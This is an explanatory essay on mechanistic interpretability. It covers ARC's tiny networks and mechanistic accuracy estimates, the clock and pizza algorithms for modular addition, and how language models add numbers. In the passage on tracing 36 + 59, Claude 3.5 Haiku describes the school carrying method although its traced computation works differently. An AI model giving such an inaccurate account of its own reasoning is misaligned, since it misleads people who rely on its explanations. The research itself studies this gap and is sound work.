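Gross and colleagues suspect there is often no short explanation, at least for people, of why such errors don't build up. If so, the problem will be worse in large networks, which have many more layers where they could do so. The networks they studied have a single layer of attention and lack several standard components of language models. They concede that their proofs led to no qualitatively new insight into the networks.

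They suggest giving up the guarantee and assuming that errors behave as they typically do. Wu (2024), in *max of k Heuristic Estimator*, had already set out to estimate a similar model's accuracy this way, by reasoning about the model without proving the result.

### A network with ten parameters

The Alignment Research Center's *AlgZoo*, published in January 2026, is a collection of even smaller networks, with between 8 and 1,408 parameters. The center, which also funded the work by Gross and colleagues, wants to explain a network by producing a mechanistic estimate of its accuracy, meaning one deduced from the network's parameters without generalising from a sample of its outputs. The estimate can be crude. If a network has to choose between ten positions, a person who has not looked at any parameters might estimate its accuracy at 10%.

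The networks that the center has studied longest find the position of the second-largest number in a list. They are recurrent, meaning they process the list one number at a time and update a few stored values, called hidden neurons, after each one. At the end, the network scores each position and picks the one with the highest score.

The smallest of these networks handles lists of two numbers, where the second-largest is simply the smaller one. It has two hidden neurons and ten parameters. The center's researchers also built a version by hand that is always right, and its arithmetic is short enough to follow. Call the hidden neurons p and q, both 0 at the start. For each number x in the list, the new values are:

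new p = max(0, −p + q + x)

new q = max(0, p − q − x)

At the end, the first position scores p − q and the second scores q − p. For the list 3, 5, p is 3 and q is 0 after the first number. After the second, p is max(0, −3 + 5) = 2 and q is max(0, 3 − 5) = 0. The first position scores 2 and the second −2, so the network correctly picks the position of the 3. For any two numbers, p ends up as the amount by which the second exceeds the first, or 0 if it doesn't, and q is the same with the two numbers swapped.

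Training produced a network with the same layout but slightly different parameters. To find out how often it is wrong, the researchers looked at the difference between its two scores. The first and second numbers are written x₀ and x₁.

second score − first score = a₀x₀ − a₁x₁

Here a₀ and a₁ are positive, and their values depend on which neurons are at 0. In four of the six cases, checking which of a₀ and a₁ is larger is enough to show that the network always picks the right position. In the other two, the input numbers are close together and have the same sign, and the network is exactly right only if a₀ and a₁ are equal. Because a₀ and a₁ differ by about 1 part in 2^11 = 2,048, the network can go wrong only when the two input numbers are almost the same.

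The error rate follows from geometry. Each list of two numbers is a point on a plane, and the network should switch its answer at the diagonal line where x₀ = x₁. Because a₀ and a₁ differ slightly, it switches at a line tilted away from the diagonal by about 1/4,096 of a radian. The network is wrong in the two thin wedges between these lines, one where both numbers are positive and one where both are negative. The inputs come from a bell curve centred on 0, which makes every direction from the centre equally likely. Together the wedges span 1/2,048 of a radian out of the 2π in a full circle, so the error rate is 1 in 2π × 2,048, or about 1 in 13,000. This is very close to the rate the researchers measured by running the network.

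Deducing this network's overall accuracy takes a handful of operations, and a person can follow every step. An equally precise estimate from samples would take tens of thousands of runs.

### Counting surprises

The Alignment Research Center has two ways to judge a mechanistic estimate. One compares its error with that of a sampling-based estimate that used the same amount of computing. The other, called surprise accounting, measures how much remains to be explained.

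The researchers measure surprise in bits, where one bit is the surprise of correctly calling a fair coin toss. The total is the surprise in everything someone had to check in the parameters to make the estimate, plus whatever is still surprising about the network's accuracy once the estimate is known. They regard a network as fully understood if this total is no larger than the number of bits of optimisation used to select it, which is roughly how far training had to narrow down the possible parameters.

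For the ten-parameter network, the researchers checked whether each parameter was positive or negative, and whether each of four parameters was larger or smaller than 1 in size. This takes 14 bits. Comparing a₀ with a₁ in the four easy cases takes 4 more. In each of the two remaining cases, a₀ and a₁ agree to within 1 part in 2^11, a coincidence that counts as 11 bits, or 22 for both. The total is about 40 bits, with almost nothing left over because the estimate is nearly exact.

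The researchers think this plausibly matches the amount of optimisation in training, since training probably had to make a₀ and a₁ almost equal for the network to work. They did not measure that amount independently, so their claim to fully understand the network rests partly on judgment.

Surprise accounting penalises explanations that merely go through every case. Six cases are manageable, but in deeper networks the number of cases grows exponentially. Checking them all would soon take more bits than writing down the parameters, and more computation than sampling.

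### From 32 parameters to 432

This problem already arises in the next network the researchers studied, which has 32 parameters and finds the second-largest of three numbers with 98.5% accuracy. The researchers used approximate symmetries in the parameters to let one check stand in for several. Their estimate is about as efficient as sampling, whereas their estimate for the ten-parameter network was vastly more efficient. They think they more or less fully understand this network, but they are less sure than they were with the smaller one. They also used what they had learned to build a version by hand that is right 99.99% of the time.

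The third network has 16 hidden neurons and 432 parameters, and it finds the second-largest of ten numbers with an accuracy of 95.3%. Here the researchers could explain only some of the parts. Two of the neurons, which they number 2 and 4, keep track of the largest number so far. At each step, neuron 2 takes on the previous sum of the two neurons, and neuron 4 takes on the amount by which the new number exceeds that sum, or 0 if it doesn't. For a list that begins 3, 8, 5, they go through these values, give or take small errors:

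| Number read | Neuron 2 | Neuron 4 | Sum of the two |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3 | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| 8 | 3 | 5 | 8 |
| 5 | 8 | 0 | 8 |

Three other neurons build on these two. Neuron 7 holds the difference between the largest number so far and the newest one. Neurons 6 and 1 do much the same, but each leaves out one recent number when finding the largest. Leaving a number out helps with this task. In the list 3, 8, 5, the largest number is still 8 without the 3 or the 5, but it drops to 5 without the 8. The drop shows that 8 is the largest number and 5 is the second-largest.

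The researchers used this idea to build a network by hand that leaves out each of the ten numbers in turn and is right 99% of the time. But it has 22 hidden neurons and the trained network has only 16, so the trained network can't work in quite the same way. The researchers explained five of the trained network's neurons, but most of the other 11 have many strong connections, and the researchers could not match them to anything in the handmade network. They also did not account for the small errors in their description of the five, which matter more as the neurons become more complicated.

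They therefore have no good mechanistic estimate of this network's accuracy. Sampling is hard to beat. An estimate from N random lists has a typical error of the square root of p(1 − p)/N, where p is the true accuracy, so running the network on 10,000 lists gives its accuracy to within about 0.2 percentage points. The Alignment Research Center has challenged other researchers to match this using the network's parameters and the same amount of computing, and says it would consider success a major breakthrough.

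One reader who took up the challenge found a simple formula that closely fits the activity of four neurons, but had not looked at most of the others. The formula uses the largest number so far, the second-largest so far, and how long ago the largest appeared. Another reader, Keane, worked out which neurons are at 0 at each step. Given that information, the rest of the calculation is only multiplication and addition, so many steps can be merged into one. But the merged step is different for every combination of positions that the two largest numbers can occupy, and with ten positions there are 90 combinations.

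Keane also found that removing almost any neuron did serious damage, and that the network was always right when every input except the two largest was set to 0. This suggests that its mistakes come from interference by the other eight numbers. Keane made some of these discoveries by watching the network run, whereas a mechanistic estimate has to deduce such facts from the parameters. No accepted solution to the challenge seems to have appeared by early October 2026.

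A few researchers and volunteers searched for a short explanation of the network and failed, which is only weak evidence that none exists. But their failure is discouraging for anyone who expects to understand large models completely, because the task is so easy and people already knew the right answer to every input.

### The matching sampling principle

The Alignment Research Center nevertheless conjectures that good mechanistic estimates always exist, which its paper *Competing with sampling* (2025) calls the matching sampling principle. According to this principle, every network design has an estimation procedure that does at least as well as sampling for the same amount of computing, if it is given a suitable explanation of the particular network. The explanation can be about as long as the network's list of parameters, but not much longer.

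As first stated, the principle was too easy to satisfy, because the explanation could contain the answer. The full version requires the procedure to use one explanation to do well on average over many randomly chosen questions about the same network. In a more practical version, another program builds up the explanation during training, using about as much compute as the training itself.

The word "mechanistic" still has no formal definition. The Alignment Research Center's *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (2026) describes the requirement as never assuming that unchecked behaviour resembles checked behaviour. Suppose a network outputs 1 on each of 100 random inputs. A sampling method would estimate that it nearly always outputs 1. A mechanistic procedure may count those 100 outputs, but it needs a reason in the parameters to conclude anything about the other inputs.

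Knowing such a reason can greatly reduce the number of runs needed to estimate a probability. Suppose a system fails only if three independent things go wrong, each with a probability of one in a million. The chance of failure is then one in 10^18, and nobody could run the system often enough to see a failure. But someone who knew that the three were independent could estimate each probability separately, with about three million runs in total, and multiply them.

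In other cases an explanation only reduces the number of inputs that need checking. *Competing with sampling* describes a circuit with 100 yes/no inputs that outputs 1 slightly less than half the time. An explanation might show that only the first ten inputs matter, but there might be no further reason why the circuit outputs 1 on 49% of their 1,024 combinations. The procedure would then have to run the circuit on each combination. So even if the principle is true, we may be able to learn some facts about a model only by running it, though on far fewer inputs than we would otherwise need.

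The principle is a bold conjecture. It would imply, for instance, that we could estimate how often one chess program beats another by reasoning about their strategies, without having them play.

### Networks that have learned nothing

The strongest evidence for the principle comes from untrained networks, whose parameters are random. In *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) studied such networks made of layers of neurons, like Nielsen's digit network. They estimated a network's average output over random inputs without running it on any input.

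Their method works out how the values in each layer are distributed. The inputs follow a bell curve with a known average and spread. The method uses these and the first layer's weights to calculate the averages of that layer's neurons, how much they vary, and how strongly they vary together. It then repeats this for each later layer, up to the output. Similarly, one can work out the average total of a thousand dice without throwing them. The values inside a network do not follow a bell curve exactly, so the method also tracks corrections called higher-order cumulants. Including more of them takes more computing and usually makes the estimate more accurate.

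Wu and colleagues prove that, for a simplified type of neuron, their best method needs less computing than sampling by a factor that grows in proportion to the network's width, as long as the number of layers is fixed and the estimate has to be fairly precise. In tests on networks with 256 neurons per layer, the method was around 1,000 times as efficient as sampling when there were two hidden layers, and 10 to 100 times as efficient when there were four. With eight, the most detailed version did worse than sampling. These comparisons count arithmetic operations. The method often takes longer to run than sampling because nobody has yet optimised the program.

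The advantage was especially large for rare events. Using about as much computing as 5,695 runs of the network, the method could estimate probabilities 100 times smaller than those runs could detect, with an error of less than 30%.

But a network with random parameters has not learned anything, so there is no generalisation to explain. The Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* (2026) compares the result to the first step of a proof by induction and expects the next step, from random networks to trained ones, to be much harder. The current method works because random parameters have no special structure. Training creates such structure, which can make some of the higher-order corrections important, and a method that ignores them will then fail.

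Results for trained networks are less encouraging so far. In *Low probability estimation*, Hilton (2025) describes experiments in estimating the chance of a very rare output from small language models. Methods that used the model's internals did better than plain sampling, but the best results came from sampling that concentrates on inputs likely to produce the rare output. The Alignment Research Center is also running a contest to improve its estimates, with at least $100,000 in prizes, but it covers only random networks (Alignment Research Center, *Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge*, 2026).

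### An explanation that nobody can read

If the matching sampling principle holds for trained networks, people will be able to learn general facts about a model without running it, or at least with fewer runs, but they may still not understand the model. *Competing with sampling* says that its explanations are meant for a program to use. One of them might be as large as the network and just as incomprehensible to a person. Hilton wonders whether "explanation" is the right word for something that only has to improve an algorithm's estimates.

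A person could follow the whole deduction for the ten-parameter network. With larger networks, Weinberger could still be right that people can't understand a learned generalisation, even if somebody found a shortcut for working out the model's accuracy. Such a shortcut also wouldn't give the network's answer for a particular list.

Even a program might not find the explanation in a network's finished parameters. According to *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, most cryptographers believe that a program can be scrambled so thoroughly that studying its code reveals nothing more than running it would. If someone scrambled a network's parameters this way, no practical analysis of them would help. The Alignment Research Center hopes to avoid this problem by recording a network's structure as training creates it, but the essay says the center's researchers do not yet fully understand any non-trivial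 problem of this kind.

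## Modular addition: a learned rule written out in trigonometry

Modular addition, the arithmetic of clock faces, is the strongest case of researchers recovering a stated rule from a trained network. Three hours after 10 o'clock it is 1 o'clock, because the count starts again after 12. To add a and b modulo p, one adds them and keeps the remainder after division by p. With p = 59, for example, 20 + 50 = 70, which leaves a remainder of 11. As with finding the largest number, people already know how to do this, so researchers were looking for the network's own method, which is nothing like long division.

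### From memorising to a general method

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a small transformer to add modulo 113. They trained it on 30% of the 12,769 (113 × 113) possible pairs of numbers and tested it on the rest. The network soon got every training pair right but did badly on the test pairs. Its test accuracy climbed to nearly 100% only after about 10,000 passes through the training pairs. Researchers call this delayed generalisation grokking.

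Although test accuracy rose suddenly, the change inside the network was gradual. For about 1,400 passes the network memorised the training pairs. Over the next 8,000 it built a general method, and then training removed what it had memorised. Nanda and colleagues attribute this to weight decay, which keeps shrinking the parameters during training, because the general method needs smaller parameters than memorising does. Without weight decay or something similar, their networks never generalised. So the same 3,800 or so examples could produce either stored answers for those pairs alone or a method that works for all 12,769 pairs.

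### The clock procedure

The network represents each number as a point on a circle of radius 1. The cosine of its angle is the point's distance to the right of the centre, and the sine is its distance above. Adding 1 to the number moves the point k/p of the way round the circle, an angle of w = 2πk/p radians, where k is a whole number called the frequency.

To add two numbers, the network adds their angles. Since it has only the cosines and sines to work with, it combines them using two identities from school trigonometry:

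cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa) cos(wb) − sin(wa) sin(wb)

sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa) cos(wb) + cos(wa) sin(wb)

A point that goes past a full turn carries on round the circle, which takes care of the remainder. The network then compares the combined angle with the angle of every possible answer c:

clock score for c = cos(2πk(a + b − c)/p)

For 20 + 50 modulo 59, the correct answer, c = 11, makes a + b − c equal to 59, which is a whole number of turns at any frequency, so its score is 1. At k = 12, the answer 12 scores only about 0.29. But 16 scores 0.99, because five steps of 12/59 of a turn come to 60/59, almost one full turn, so a network whose arithmetic is slightly off could easily output 16.

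Adding up the scores from several frequencies solves this problem. At k = 18, the answer 16 scores −0.99, which cancels its high score at k = 12. With four equally weighted frequencies, 12, 18, 21 and 22, the right answer is far ahead of all the others, and its closest rivals are 30 and 51, which tie:

| Answer c | k = 12 | k = 18 | Total for k = 12, 18, 21, 22 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 11 (correct) | 1.00 | 1.00 | 4.00 |
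| 12 | 0.29 | −0.34 | −1.37 |
| 16 | 0.99 | −0.99 | 0.85 |
| 30 | 0.66 | 0.29 | 1.89 |

The network that Nanda and colleagues studied most closely uses the frequencies 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. Four others, trained from different random starts, use the same procedure with three or four frequencies each. The random start therefore affects which frequencies a network uses, but all five networks give the same answers.

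The network produces 113 scores for each of the 12,769 pairs, about 1.4 million in all. The clock formula, with one adjustable weight for each of the five frequencies, accounts for 95% of the variation in the scores. When Nanda and colleagues replaced the network's scores with the formula's, the test error fell from 2.4 × 10⁻⁷ to 4.7 × 10⁻⁸. The remaining 5% of the variation is therefore mostly noise that makes the network slightly worse. When they removed the five frequencies from the network's scores, it did no better than guessing.

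This rule is fully stated, so anyone with a pocket calculator could apply it without the network, but adding the numbers and taking the remainder gives the same answers with much less work.

### The pizza procedure

The clock procedure has to multiply cosines and sines of the two inputs, which a transformer can do with its attention step. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) fixed the attention so that it always gave both inputs the same weight. The networks still learned to add modulo 59, but by a different method.

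The numbers again lie on a circle, and the network finds the midpoint between the points for a and b. Seen from the centre, the midpoint lies halfway between the two angles, so doubling its angle gives their sum. At k = 12, the number 20 is 4/59 of the way round and 50 is 10/59 of the way round. Their midpoint is in the direction 7/59, which doubles to 14/59, the position of 11. If the midpoint falls on the opposite side of the centre, its angle is off by half a turn, but doubling makes this a full turn, which doesn't change the answer. Each answer thus corresponds to a pair of opposite slices of the disc, hence the name.

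pizza score for c = |cos(πk(a − b)/p)| × cos(2πk(a + b − c)/p)

The extra factor is the midpoint's distance from the centre. For 20 and 50 it is about 0.95, so the scores shrink only slightly. But 20 and 47 are almost opposite each other on the circle, so their factor is about 0.03. All the scores are then close to 0, and small errors can change which is highest. At k = 18 the same pair has a factor of 0.73, so a second circle can separate the scores when the first can't. When Zhong and colleagues left one network with a single circle, its accuracy fell to 32.8%, compared with 100% with six circles.

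They told the procedures apart by comparing each formula with the network's scores. With one circle isolated, the pizza formula accounted for about 99% of the variation in the scores and the clock formula for about 75%. They also trained networks with different attention strengths, from fixed attention to fully adjustable. As the strength increased, the networks switched fairly sharply from pizza to clock, and wider networks switched at a higher strength. Some networks may use both procedures at once, on different circles.

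The two formulas cover only a minority of the networks that Zhong and colleagues trained, even though the task takes one line to define. Only 34.31% of the one-layer networks, and between 6% and 12% of those with two to four layers, passed a strict test of whether the learned points form circles. In some of the others, the points form a line or a looping curve in three dimensions. Zhong and colleagues left open how these networks add.

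### Rectangles under a curve

Even in the networks that use circles, nobody could explain how the middle layer turns its inputs into its outputs. Its neurons are simple, as each outputs its weighted total, or 0 if the total is negative. Researchers knew what went into the layer and what came out only because they had run it on every possible pair of numbers. Those runs confirmed that the layer in a pizza network doubles the midpoint's angle, but did not show how.

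Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Modular Addition Without Black-Boxes*, found an answer in a pizza network with 512 neurons and the frequencies 12, 18, 21 and 22. Each neuron works mainly at one frequency. Its input is a wave, shifted by an angle φ that differs from neuron to neuron. Its effect on the answers is also a wave, and the shift of this second wave is almost exactly 2φ. Leaving aside the pizza factor, a neuron adds this much to the score of answer c, multiplied by a weight of its own:

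max(0, cos(w(a + b)/2 + φ)) × cos(wc + 2φ)

For given values of a, b and c, this expression traces a curve as φ goes round the circle. The area under the curve has an exact formula:

∫ max(0, cos(w(a + b)/2 + φ)) cos(wc + 2φ) dφ = ⅔ cos(w(a + b − c)), for φ from −π to π

The right-hand side is the clock score multiplied by a constant. The network has a limited number of neurons, so it approximates the area under the curve by adding up thin rectangles, a method called numerical integration. Each neuron supplies one rectangle, with the expression above as its height and the neuron's weight as its width. The method works because the shifts φ are spread fairly evenly round the circle, so the rectangles cover the whole curve.

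Yip and colleagues tested this account by the length of the proof it allows, as Gross and colleagues had done for networks that find the largest number. They calculated a limit on the rectangles' error that holds for all 59 × 59 = 3,481 pairs, without running the layer on each one. The time this calculation takes grows in proportion to the number of parameters.

For the four frequencies, the guaranteed limits on the error range from 0.48 to 0.70 of the average size of the area. The actual errors, which Yip and colleagues found by brute force, are between 0.03 and 0.05. A limit below 1 is evidence that the account describes something real about the layer. But it can't guarantee that the network adds correctly, since an error half as large as the score could put a wrong answer first. The limit is loose because it assumes that errors never cancel. A stretch of the curve with too many rectangles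 often lies next to one with too few, but Yip and colleagues know of no quick way to account for this cancellation.

Yip and colleagues then repeated parts of the analysis on 150 more networks with different random starts and different training pairs. In 100 of the 151 networks, every neuron had the same main frequency in its input and its output, and another 27 had fewer than ten exceptions each. They ran the error calculations only on those 100. The rectangles came within 10% of the true area for 82% of the frequencies, and the typical guaranteed error limit was 0.40, compared with 0.85 for a naive estimate. They conclude that most trained networks work this way. The figures support "most", but about a third of the networks were excluded before the main test.

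The analysis also explained a puzzling result about the pizza networks. The clock formula accounted for 98% of the variation in the main network's overall scores and the pizza formula for 86%, even though the network had fixed attention. Yip and colleagues traced this to a second, weaker wave in most neurons, at twice the main frequency. This wave adds to the right answer's score when the two numbers are nearly opposite on the circle, which is where the pizza procedure fails. For 20 and 47, it adds almost its full strength. Zhong and colleagues had already described a similar correction, from extra circles at twice the frequency, but thought it played no significant part in the network's final answers.

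### One account for all the networks

The pizza and clock procedures may be less different than they first appeared if a second wave can make a pizza network's scores look like a clock's. McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025) argue in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* that both are versions of one method, which they call the approximate Chinese Remainder Theorem.

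The ordinary Chinese Remainder Theorem lets us identify a number from its remainders. Suppose a number below 91 leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 7 and 10 when divided by 13. The first remainder limits it to 3, 10, 17 and so on, and the second to 10, 23, 36 and so on. Only 10 is in both lists. This works because 91 = 7 × 13, but 59 is prime and can't be split this way.

The networks use a looser kind of group, made up of numbers that lie close together on one of the circles. At k = 12, neighbouring points on the circle stand for numbers 5 apart, so one such group is 1, 6, 11, 16 and 21. At k = 18, neighbours are 23 apart, counting modulo 59, and 11 belongs to a group with 24, 47, 34 and 57. A neuron is most active when the answer is in its group, and only 11 is in both of these. (Real neurons respond more weakly to numbers further round the circle as well, so the network weighs up the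 groups instead of strictly intersecting them.)

This account also predicts how many frequencies a network needs. McCracken and colleagues prove that a number proportional to the logarithm of p is enough to separate the right answer clearly from the others, so squaring p only doubles the requirement. The number of frequencies in their trained networks follows this pattern for both prime and composite p. They could also replace the neurons with simple combinations of waves without losing accuracy, in networks with one to four layers and across a wide range of training settings. Deeper transformers needed somewhat more complicated waves after the first layer.

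McCracken and colleagues' tests included the network designs that Zhong and colleagues had used. They looked for waves in the neurons, whereas Zhong and colleagues, in their strict test, looked for circles in the points that represent the input numbers. Some of the networks that failed the circle test may therefore use the same general method.

*On the geometry and topology of representations* (Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues, 2025), by many of the same researchers, goes further and argues that clock and pizza are the same algorithm. It compares whole groups of neurons across hundreds of networks and finds that they form equivalent shapes. How far this contradicts Zhong and colleagues depends on how much detail a description of an algorithm should include. The pizza factor measures a real difference, but someone who only wants to know how a network narrows down the answer can ignore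 it.

*Beyond Neural Collapse* (2026), which comes from outside this group, calls the circular arrangement a robust regularity and lists seven studies that report it. McCracken and colleagues can't explain why some one-layer networks use every available frequency, while adding a layer or a learned representation of the inputs reduces the number to a handful. They also don't know how many neurons each frequency needs. They find it telling that such questions remain open for a task mathematicians understand so well.

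Multiplication modulo p long looked like a harder case, because networks trained on it seemed to use all frequencies at once. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) attributes this to the earlier analysis, which used waves suited to addition. Modulo 7, for instance, every number except 0 is a power of 3, so one can multiply two of these numbers by adding their exponents. Since 6 is 3³ and 4 is 3⁴, their product is 3⁷, which is the same as 3¹ because the powers repeat every six steps. Ordinary multiplication gives the same answer, since 6 × 4 = 24, which leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 7. When the researchers relabelled the numbers by their exponents, they found that a network trained to multiply modulo 113 used a few clean frequencies, like the networks that add. The network's method had a short description, but people could see it only once they analysed the network with the right mathematics.

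### A network with no formula to find

In all these studies, the researchers chose the task and knew its rule in advance. In 2023 the AI safety researcher Stephen Casper set a harder test by publishing a trained transformer without revealing the rule it was trained on. The network takes two numbers from 0 to 112 and outputs 0 or 1. It labels 98.6% of all pairs correctly and, by Casper's figures, about 97% of those outside its training data. He challenged readers to work out both the labelling function, which determines which pairs should get a 1, and how the network worked.

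Two researchers explained much of how the network worked but did not find the labelling function. In their account, the network looks up a value for each of the two numbers, adds the values and checks whether the total passes a threshold. It does the same with a second set of values, and outputs 1 only if both totals pass. The values fill four lists of 114 numbers each, and the researchers found no formula behind them. This simplified scheme matches the full network on 91.5% of pairs. The researchers concluded that the network had memorised its training data in compressed form and filled in most of the other pairs from nearby ones. They argued that nobody could read the labelling function out of the network, because the network had never learned it.

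Casper accepted this as a solution, with a reservation. He thought researchers had encouraged a false belief that networks work out neat, hidden programs through their choice of problems to study. If networks mostly fill in gaps between examples, he argued, people should not expect to find anything like the addition networks' trigonometry. Even an excellent account of how a network works might then teach them little about its subject.

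Another researcher spent about a month on the same network and disputed this verdict. If the pairs are arranged in a grid, with one row for each value of the first number, Casper's labelling function makes every row all 0s, all 1s, or a sequence that switches between them once or twice. The researcher argued that the network builds these patterns by combining a few simple rules, such as one that marks a stretch at the right-hand end of a row as 0. Four of the network's 1,024 neurons are enough to reproduce its answers on 98.7% of pairs. The network never makes a mistake in rows without a switch and tends to make most of its mistakes in rows with two. The researcher also set another transformer's parameters by hand, using a similar scheme, and it matched the labelling function perfectly.

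Casper found the case for this structure compelling. But the handmade transformer shows only that such a scheme can work, and the researcher admitted being unsure whether the trained network uses it. The researcher also knew the labelling function beforehand and drew its boundaries on charts of the neurons' activity, so the analysis does not show that anyone could have recovered the function from the network alone.

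It is hard to say which account is right. The first two researchers had tested theirs by replacing values inside the network that, by their explanation, should not matter, and accuracy fell only from 98.6% to about 94%. If their account is wrong, a demanding test did not reveal the error. The two accounts may be partly compatible, since the network could have a coherent scheme for the patterns and still estimate from nearby examples where each row switches. Neither account gives a formula for those switching points, so anyone applying what the network learned would have to look up its stored values for the numbers in question.

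## Ordinary addition in language models: many partial rules at once

Schoolchildren learn to add 36 and 59 by adding the ones, carrying if necessary, and then adding the tens. Language models learn to add small numbers by predicting text. Researchers who examined the computations inside several of these models did not find the school method, and they disagree about whether the models use a single procedure or thousands of small rules.

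### Neurons that each respond to a simple pattern

Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, studied four language models, mainly Llama3-8B. Language models read and write text in units called tokens. In Llama3-8B, each whole number up to 1,000 is a single token, so the model does not receive the digits separately. It answers 226 − 68 in one step by scoring every token and outputting the highest-scoring one.

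The researchers located the important parts of the model by activation patching. An activation is a number the model computes while it runs. They ran the model on another problem, such as 21 + 17, and stored its activations. Then they ran it on 226 − 68, but replaced one part's activations with the stored ones. They counted that part as important if the replacement made the model less likely to answer 158 and more likely to answer 38. They found that a few attention steps copy the two numbers and the operation to the position of the equals sign. Layers of neurons in the second half of the network then build up the answer there.

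The model still answers correctly if only 200 neurons in each layer, about 1.5% of them, work normally and the rest stay at their average values. That makes 3,200 neurons across 16 layers for each of the four operations. About 45% of the neurons important for one operation are important for that operation only.

Nikankin and colleagues plotted each neuron's activation against the two numbers in the problem, and many of the plots show a pattern that a person can name. One neuron is active on subtractions with answers between 150 and 180 and raises the scores of numbers in that range. Others are active when the first number is even, or when one of the numbers falls within a certain range. A neuron that depends on only one number often supplies information to later layers instead of directly raising an answer's score. The researchers call these patterns heuristics, partial rules that help on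 some inputs but do not determine the answer alone.

The model gets its answer by adding up small effects from many neurons. If only three neurons were active for 226 − 68, one might add a point to every number from 150 to 180, another to every number from 130 to 165, and the third to every number ending in 8. Only 158 would get all three points. The real model works the same way, but with far more neurons, which contribute unequally.

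### How much the heuristics account for

By the researchers' main measure, the parts they located account for 96% of the model's performance on arithmetic. The measure compares the score of the right answer with the highest score, on problems that the full model already answers correctly, so 96% is not the share of problems that those parts alone get right. The figure is also for whole layers, before the researchers narrowed them down to 200 neurons each.

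They assigned 91% of the 3,200 neurons to at least one type of heuristic. The standard was fairly loose, since a neuron qualified if the problems that activated it most overlapped by more than 60% with the problems the heuristic applies to.

Switching neurons off gives better evidence. When the researchers did this to all the neurons of one heuristic type, accuracy on the problems that fitted that heuristic fell from 95% by an average of 29 percentage points, and by less on other problems. The model could still solve many of the affected problems because other heuristics also favoured the right answer. In Pythia-6.9B, another of the four models, switching off the 25 best-matching neurons in each layer brought accuracy close to zero. These experiments show that the labels identify neurons that matter for a given problem, but not how well the written rules would add on their own, because nobody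 replaced the neurons with the rules.

The researchers also tested whether the model gets some problems wrong because too few heuristics apply to them. The problems it got wrong had more matching neurons on average than the ones it got right, but those neurons gave the right answer slightly less support in total.

Pythia's developers published copies of the model from different stages of its training, so Nikankin and colleagues could track how the heuristics developed. The heuristics built up gradually and were already the main source of correct answers in the earliest copy that could do arithmetic well. The researchers found no sign that the heuristics had replaced an earlier method, whereas the modular-addition networks memorised their examples first.

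### Tracing 36 + 59

Researchers at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from October 2024, computed a single sum. *Circuit Tracing*, by Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, describes the method. They train a replacement model that imitates the original's layers of neurons using units called features, which are easier to interpret. They then trace which features affect which others.

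*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) traces two paths in a model's calculation of 36 + 59. One path estimates the size of the answer. A feature for adding something near 57 feeds into another for adding something near 36 to something near 60, which feeds into a feature for sums near 92. The other path finds the last digit. It combines the 6 in 36 with the 9 in 59, and a feature that works like an entry in an addition table indicates that the sum ends in 5.

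The model then combines the estimate, 92, with the last digit, 5. The closest number to 92 that ends in 5 is 95, so the model outputs 95 without having to carry a 1. However, this method works only if the estimate is off by less than 5. With an estimate of 89, the closest number ending in 5 would be 85, so a model that adds this way should sometimes be wrong by exactly 10.

When the researchers asked the model how it had got its answer, it described the school method, saying it had added 6 and 9 to get 15, "carried the 1", and added the tens. They traced the sum in this conversation too and found the same features as before, so the reply did not accurately describe the calculation. Lindsey and colleagues explain that the model learns to add and learns to explain addition in separate ways, and that its explanations imitate those people wrote in its training text. Asking a model for its rule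 can therefore produce a correct rule that the model does not use.

The table entry for 6 and 9 is also active outside arithmetic exercises. One example is a table of astronomical measurements, where a period that starts at minute 6 and lasts about 39 minutes should end at minute 45. Another is a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, where the model has to predict the year. The journal's first volume came out in 1960, so the year is 1959 plus 36, or 1995. When the researchers replaced this entry with the one for 9 and 9, the prediction changed to 1998. The entry covers a wide range of texts that have little in common except the need to add, whereas Weinberger describes learned generalisations as tied to very specific configurations of data.

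These findings come from prompts where the method worked. Lindsey and colleagues say it gave them satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and even then captured only a small fraction of what the model does. They also tested some of the links by changing features in the original model, because the replacement model imitates it imperfectly and could mislead them.

### Numbers on a helix

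Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, give a more unified account. They studied GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama3.1-8B on all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. The models got 80.5%, 77.2% and 98.0% right.

They found that each model represents a number partly as a position on a line and partly as positions on four circles. The circles repeat every 2, 5, 10 and 100 numbers. A line combined with one circle makes a helix, the shape of a coiled spring, and Kantamneni and Tegmark use the word for the whole arrangement. It describes a number a with nine values, namely a itself and two for each circle:

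cos(2πa/T) and sin(2πa/T), for T = 2, 5, 10 and 100

They propose that the models add by turning these circles, much as the clock procedure does in modular addition. For 36 + 59, the positions combine as follows, measured in turns:

| Circle repeats every | 36 | 59 | Combined position | What it says about the sum |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 | Odd |
| 5 | 1/5 | 4/5 | 0 | Divisible by 5 |
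| 10 | 6/10 | 9/10 | 5/10 | Ends in 5 |
| 100 | 36/100 | 59/100 | 95/100 | Last two digits are 95 |

The last circle would be enough if the arithmetic were exact, but its neighbouring numbers are only 3.6 degrees apart, so a small error could change the answer. Neighbours on the circle that repeats every 10 are 36 degrees apart. Kantamneni and Tegmark suspect that models use circles for this reason, and compare them to decimal digits, which are more precise than marks on a slide rule.

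To test whether GPT-J uses the helix, researchers gave it one sum and replaced its activations for the first number with those for a different number. At the most effective layer, this raised the score of the new sum's answer by 8.34. Activations calculated from the nine-value helix raised it by 7.21, so the helix keeps most of the information that matters for addition. A standard statistical summary of the same size raised it by 6.13, and a polynomial formula by only 3.09.

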